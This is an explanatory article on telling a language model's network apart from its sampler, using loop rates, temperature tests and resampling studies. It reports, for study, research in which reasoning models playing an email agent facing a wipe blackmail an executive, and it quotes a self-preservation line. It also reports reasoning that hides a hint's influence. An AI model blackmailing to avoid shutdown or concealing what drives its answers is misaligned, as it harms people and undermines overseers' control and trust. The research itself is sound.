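Suppose the token that starts the unwanted passage has a probability of 0.95. Almost any sampler would usually pick it, so the network and the earlier text largely explain that step. If its probability is 0.02 and the system used plain sampling, the sampler happened to draw an unlikely token. If the system was instead supposed to use greedy decoding, and another token has a probability of 0.90, then something between the logits and the chosen token changed the result. It could be a penalty, or a bug like the one that made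 Claude's sampler drop its most probable token.

A cause that acts through many small choices can be hard to see in a single distribution. To study this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a response that gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

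They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the original reasoning, and had the model finish the response 100 times. They repeated this, keeping more of the reasoning each time. The share of responses that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. One small difference was that the word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. At most positions, the next-token distribution would probably have looked unremarkable.

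### Change one part at a time

An investigator can test the sampler by changing its settings while keeping the network and prompt fixed. In another of Simmons' examples, the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. Greedy decoding produces heads every time, while a sampler that draws from the top two tokens produces heads about 51% of the time, which is close to a fair coin. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the sampler.

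This shows that the sampler matters for that network. The network matters too, since swapping its two probabilities would make greedy decoding produce tails every time.

Changing the temperature also changes the text the network receives later. If raising the temperature from the first token reduces looping, fewer loops may have started, or the model may have escaped from more of them. Raising the temperature only after a loop has begun would measure escapes separately.

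To test the network, the investigator keeps the sampler fixed and changes the weights. If Simmons' network gives heads a probability of 0.9, sampling from the top two tokens reproduces that bias in the output, and only a different network fixes it. With real models, the investigator can edit neurons, train the network further or compare related models, and the conclusion is more precise when the two networks differ in fewer ways.

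The comparison between QwQ-32B and its student, for example, can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Pipis and colleagues also report a comparison that largely avoids this problem, because size can't explain the difference between the two models. Phi-4, an ordinary chat model, looped very little under greedy decoding, while Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made by training Phi-4 further, looped in 43% of responses. The chat model had fewer chances to loop, because it had a lower token limit and tends to write shorter responses, but Pipis and colleagues also used a looser definition of looping for it, which would tend to raise its count.

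### The student and the teacher at two temperatures

Changing both the network and the sampler gives four combinations. Pipis and colleagues show the loop rates at temperature 1 for the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, and the teacher, QwQ-32B, only in a chart, and write that looping "largely disappears" at higher temperatures. The table therefore combines the measured rates at temperature 0 with assumed rates of 2% and 1% at temperature 1.

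| Network | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 30% | 2% |
| Teacher | 4% | 1% |

Switching from the student at temperature 0 to the teacher at temperature 1 lowers the loop rate by 29 percentage points. If the temperature changes first, it accounts for 28 of those points and the network for 1. If the network changes first, it accounts for 26 and the temperature for 3. The sampler's share of the improvement is therefore 97% or 10%, depending on the order.

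The shares differ so much because 25 of the 29 points occur only when the student and greedy decoding are combined ($30 - 2 - 4 + 1 = 25$), and changing either one removes them. Averaging the two orders would give the sampler 53%, but that number doesn't predict the effect of any change someone could make. The exact values at temperature 1 matter little here, since 5% and 2% would still give the sampler a share of 89% or 7%, depending on the order.

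Whether the network or the sampler is responsible depends on which cases are compared. At temperature 0, the student loops more than the teacher because of its network, since both models use greedy decoding. The student loops less at temperature 1 than at temperature 0 because of the sampler, since its weights haven't changed.

The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model at two temperatures, starting from each of their three cuts in the student's looping responses. The table shows how many continuations made progress, as judged by GPT-5. Progress meant finding a key idea in the letter problem, correcting the mistake at the contradiction, or finishing the count in the final loop.

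| Where the text was cut | Student, 0.7 | Student, 1.0 | Teacher, 0.7 | Teacher, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter problem, before the final loop | 1 | 8 | 34 | 32 |
| Divisibility problem, at the first contradiction | 19 | 21 | 50 | 48 |
| Divisibility problem, in the final loop | 10 | 27 | 34 | 42 |

At the first two points, replacing the network helped far more than raising the temperature. In the letter problem, raising the temperature increased the student's successes from 1 to 8, while the teacher succeeded 34 times. Temperature mattered much more in the final loop, where raising it increased the student's successes from 10 to 27. Even at the higher temperature, the student made progress in only 16% of continuations in the letter problem, so counting only loops would wrongly suggest that a high temperature nearly fixes the student.

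With 50 continuations per cell, differences of a few successes could easily be due to chance.

### Regenerating a response sentence by sentence

Sampling many continuations from the same point can also show which parts of a response matter. Macar and colleagues used this method on a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on AI agents that act against their operators. A model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the new chief technology officer, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him.

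They tested four open reasoning models at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. For each model, they collected 20 responses that ended in blackmail. They then went through the reasoning in each response, deleted everything from a given sentence onwards, and generated 100 new continuations from that point. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

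To measure how much a sentence $S_i$ matters, they kept the continuations in which the new sentence in its place, $T_i$, had a different meaning. They then compared the outcomes:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence in place and $A'$ is the outcome after resampling. The KL divergence is zero if replacing the sentence makes no difference.

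This measure misses ideas that reappear. If the model drops a sentence about Kyle's affair but mentions the affair three sentences later, the outcome may stay the same even though the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again each time the idea reappeared, and counted how many times they had to do this before it stopped reappearing. They call this number the sentence's resilience. They also calculated a second version of importance that uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

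Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, usually disappearing after one to four resamplings. Their importance by the second measure was also small, only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were equally likely and the only possible outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a shift of about 4 percentage points in the probability of blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about his affair, had a larger effect.

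The resampling results suggest that the model would usually have threatened Kyle even without writing the sentence "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader who saw only one transcript, with that sentence followed by a threat, would probably have concluded that the model made the threat because it wanted to survive.

A sentence can predict the outcome almost perfectly while barely affecting it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. Responses containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

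The blackmail result doesn't rule out an influence from self-preservation. Every continuation still follows the emails announcing the wipe, so the network can respond to the threat without mentioning its survival. Changing those emails would test whether it does. Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding and acknowledge that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes. Selection may also affect the second measure, since continuations that never return to survival could differ from the others in other ways.

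### Changing the draw without changing the settings

The same study shows how much can depend on a single draw. Macar and colleagues tried to prevent blackmail by adding a sentence to the reasoning, such as one expressing doubt or an ethical concern. The sentences that were handwritten or taken from other responses had little effect on the final decision, and the models often ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them.

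For comparison, the researchers had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences and selected ones with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The network and sampler settings were the same throughout, so the sentence the model happened to write could determine whether it made a threat. Because the researchers chose the sentences, the experiment doesn't show how often the model would write them unprompted.

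Investigators should also be careful when inserting handwritten text. If an inserted sentence has no effect on the model's output, the reason may be that it doesn't fit the surrounding text, and a sentence the model could have generated itself might have changed the outcome.

Regenerating takes a lot of compute, since a response with 60 sentences would need 6,000 continuations at 100 per sentence. It also can't identify which sentence mattered most if every continuation ends in the same way.

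### Where to draw the boundary of the system

These tests can show the effect of changing the network, the settings or a single draw, but they don't determine which of these are part of "the model". There are four main ways to define "the model".

The narrowest definition of a language model includes only the network. This definition suits questions about training, because training changes only the weights. It also lets researchers compare networks that different companies run with different settings. But a network alone doesn't write text, so it has no loop rate or refusal rate until someone chooses a sampler. Even plain sampling at temperature 1, which uses the network's probabilities unchanged, is a choice of sampler. GPT-2 almost never looped with it but usually did with greedy decoding.

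Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for including an idealised sampler. In this view, each token is drawn truly at random, with probabilities set by the network and the sampling settings, and how a computer imitates randomness doesn't matter. Changing the temperature therefore effectively changes the model.

The choice matters for questions about what would have happened. Suppose a model refused a request $x$. Would it have refused a differently worded request $x^*$? Beckers argues that one can answer this by running the model on the new wording, as many times as necessary:

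$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y,\, X = x,\, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

The left side is the probability that the answer would have been $y^*$, given that the model actually answered $y$ to $x$. The right side doesn't include the actual answer. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so with a truly random sampler, a draw made after one prompt carries no information about what the draw would have been after another.

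The third option is to include the literal program with its seed. One could then keep the same pseudo-random numbers and change only the prompt, but the result would depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as the order in which the program lists the tokens. Suppose "I can't" has a probability of 0.35 and the program assigns it the numbers from 0 to 0.35. If the model refused, the number must have been below 0.35. Suppose the new wording lowers the probability of "I can't" to 0.20. If the program still puts that token first, the model would have refused with probability $0.20/0.35$, or 57%. If the program sorts tokens by probability and "Sure" now comes first with 0.40, the model would not have refused. With an idealised sampler, the probability of refusal is 20% in both cases.

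Beckers makes a similar point with a program that takes its random seed from the clock. The output the model would have produced for a different prompt could then depend on whether the program ran on Tuesday or Wednesday.

However, only the literal program can fully explain why a system produced a particular transcript. It is also the right level for finding bugs in the sampler. An idealised sampler never drops the most probable token by mistake, so the fault in Claude's token selection wouldn't exist in Beckers' model. The main practical difficulty is that nobody can reconstruct the random draws later unless the system recorded them or the seed.

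Beckers also discusses a compromise by Chatzi and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues, who replace the usual sampler with one that stores its random numbers and favours new answers close to the original. This can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models, but it is a poor fit for explanations based on finding a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer. It can also distort the probabilities for no clear reason. In one example, it changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.35 and 0.65.

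Simmons's definition of a language model falls between the idealised sampler and the literal program. It pairs a next-token distribution with a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. The random numbers come from outside the model. The definition makes it easy to describe two models that share a network and differ only in their samplers. It works for greedy decoding, top-k and top-p. To cover a repetition penalty, the function would also have to take the tokens that have already appeared as input.

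The widest definition covers the whole process over time, including the growing text and, for agents, the replies from users and programs. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) study part of this process by stopping a model at several points in its reasoning, sampling many continuations from each, and recording how often each final answer occurs. In one example, 12 is the most likely answer at first, but 18 overtakes it as the reasoning continues, a change that the final answer alone wouldn't reveal.

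Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also use these records to classify mistakes. If the correct answer is still the most likely one at the end of the reasoning but the model gives another, they call the mistake a stochastic miss, and it is largely due to the final draws. If the correct answer was never the most likely one, an unlucky final draw isn't a good explanation. The classification doesn't fully separate the network's effect from the sampler's, though, because they use a sampler to produce all the continuations.

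Studying the whole process is the best way to explain how early choices affect later ones, but almost everything then becomes part of the cause, including the user's replies, which makes it harder to decide what to fix. For most questions about how often a model does something, the idealised sampler is the most practical thing to study, provided the settings are stated. An engineer investigating a single corrupted answer still needs to examine the literal program.

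### Networks trained with a particular sampler

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate the network's effects from the sampler's. During training, the system generates answers with a particular sampler, scores them, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting network may work well only with a similar sampler. One could therefore object that it makes no sense to attribute the system's behavior to one or the other.

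The objection has some merit. Suppose two networks each learn to choose the right token 90% of the time, one with a sampler at temperature 1 and the other with a sampler at temperature 0.5. The second network needs a gap between logits only half as large as the first network does.

| Network trained at | Right token at temperature 0.5 | Right token at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 98.8% | 90% |
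| Temperature 0.5 | 90% | 75% |

The two networks behave identically when each uses the temperature it was trained with. Someone who compared only their unmodified distributions, 90% and 75%, would conclude that the second had learned less. Testing both networks at the same temperature may not be a fair comparison either. The investigator should also test each network with the sampler used in its training, if the developer discloses it.

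But the training history doesn't make the network and the sampler inseparable. An engineer can still run either network at either temperature, and the table shows the results. These tests show what the weights do with different samplers, whatever training history led to those weights. If a network were strongly fitted to its sampler, the tests would show a large combined effect, like the 25 points in the loop example. To test for this fit directly, an engineer could train copies of one network with different samplers and then run every copy with every sampler.

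Evidence on how much this matters for loops is limited. Google describes Gemini 3's reasoning as optimised for the default temperature, which would be consistent with a close fit. Pipis and colleagues compared Phi-4-reasoning with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had additional reinforcement learning, and found that the two looped about equally often under greedy decoding. However, this is only one pair of models, and the additional training was light.

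Pipis and colleagues also argue that their explanation for loops still applies to networks trained with reinforcement learning, which they compare to training a network on the best of several of its own answers. Those answers are better than the network's typical ones, so the network may still fail to learn the difficult steps and fall back on easy ones that cause loops.

### What outsiders can still test

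Users of a commercial service usually can't see the logits or change the weights. Changing the sampler settings used to be the easiest test available to them, but some services no longer allow it.

Outsiders can sometimes infer a service's hidden sampling settings from its output. In 2023, Ippolito and colleagues described ways to tell whether a service used top-k or top-p. If a prompt allows hundreds of plausible first words but thousands of requests produce only 40 different ones, the service probably uses top-k with $k = 40$.

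Temperature is much harder to infer. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 0.5 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 1, so an outsider can't tell from the output alone whether a service uses a low temperature or a network with more concentrated probabilities. To tell which, they would need to know something about the network's probabilities at temperature 1.

Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom sampler settings, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly do too. According to Schmalbach, requests that include these settings still succeed on the two Gemini models, so developers may not notice that the settings have no effect.

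If an API ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, someone who sends the same prompt at temperatures 0 and 1 and gets equally varied answers might conclude that the behaviour comes from the network, even though the sampler never changed. Schmalbach reports that future Gemini generations will return an error for such requests, which would prevent this mistake.

Google suggests using instructions to make answers more consistent. However, an investigator who adds instructions instead of changing the temperature hasn't tested the sampler, even if the behaviour stops, because instructions change the text that the network receives.

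Users can still send the same prompt many times and count the results, which measures the behaviour of the whole service. Continuing from a chosen point in an answer may be harder. Developers have done this by supplying the beginning of the model's reply, but Schmalbach says Google now directs them in its guide to use instructions or structured output instead. Without that option, an outsider can't repeat the sentence-by-sentence test on a Gemini answer.
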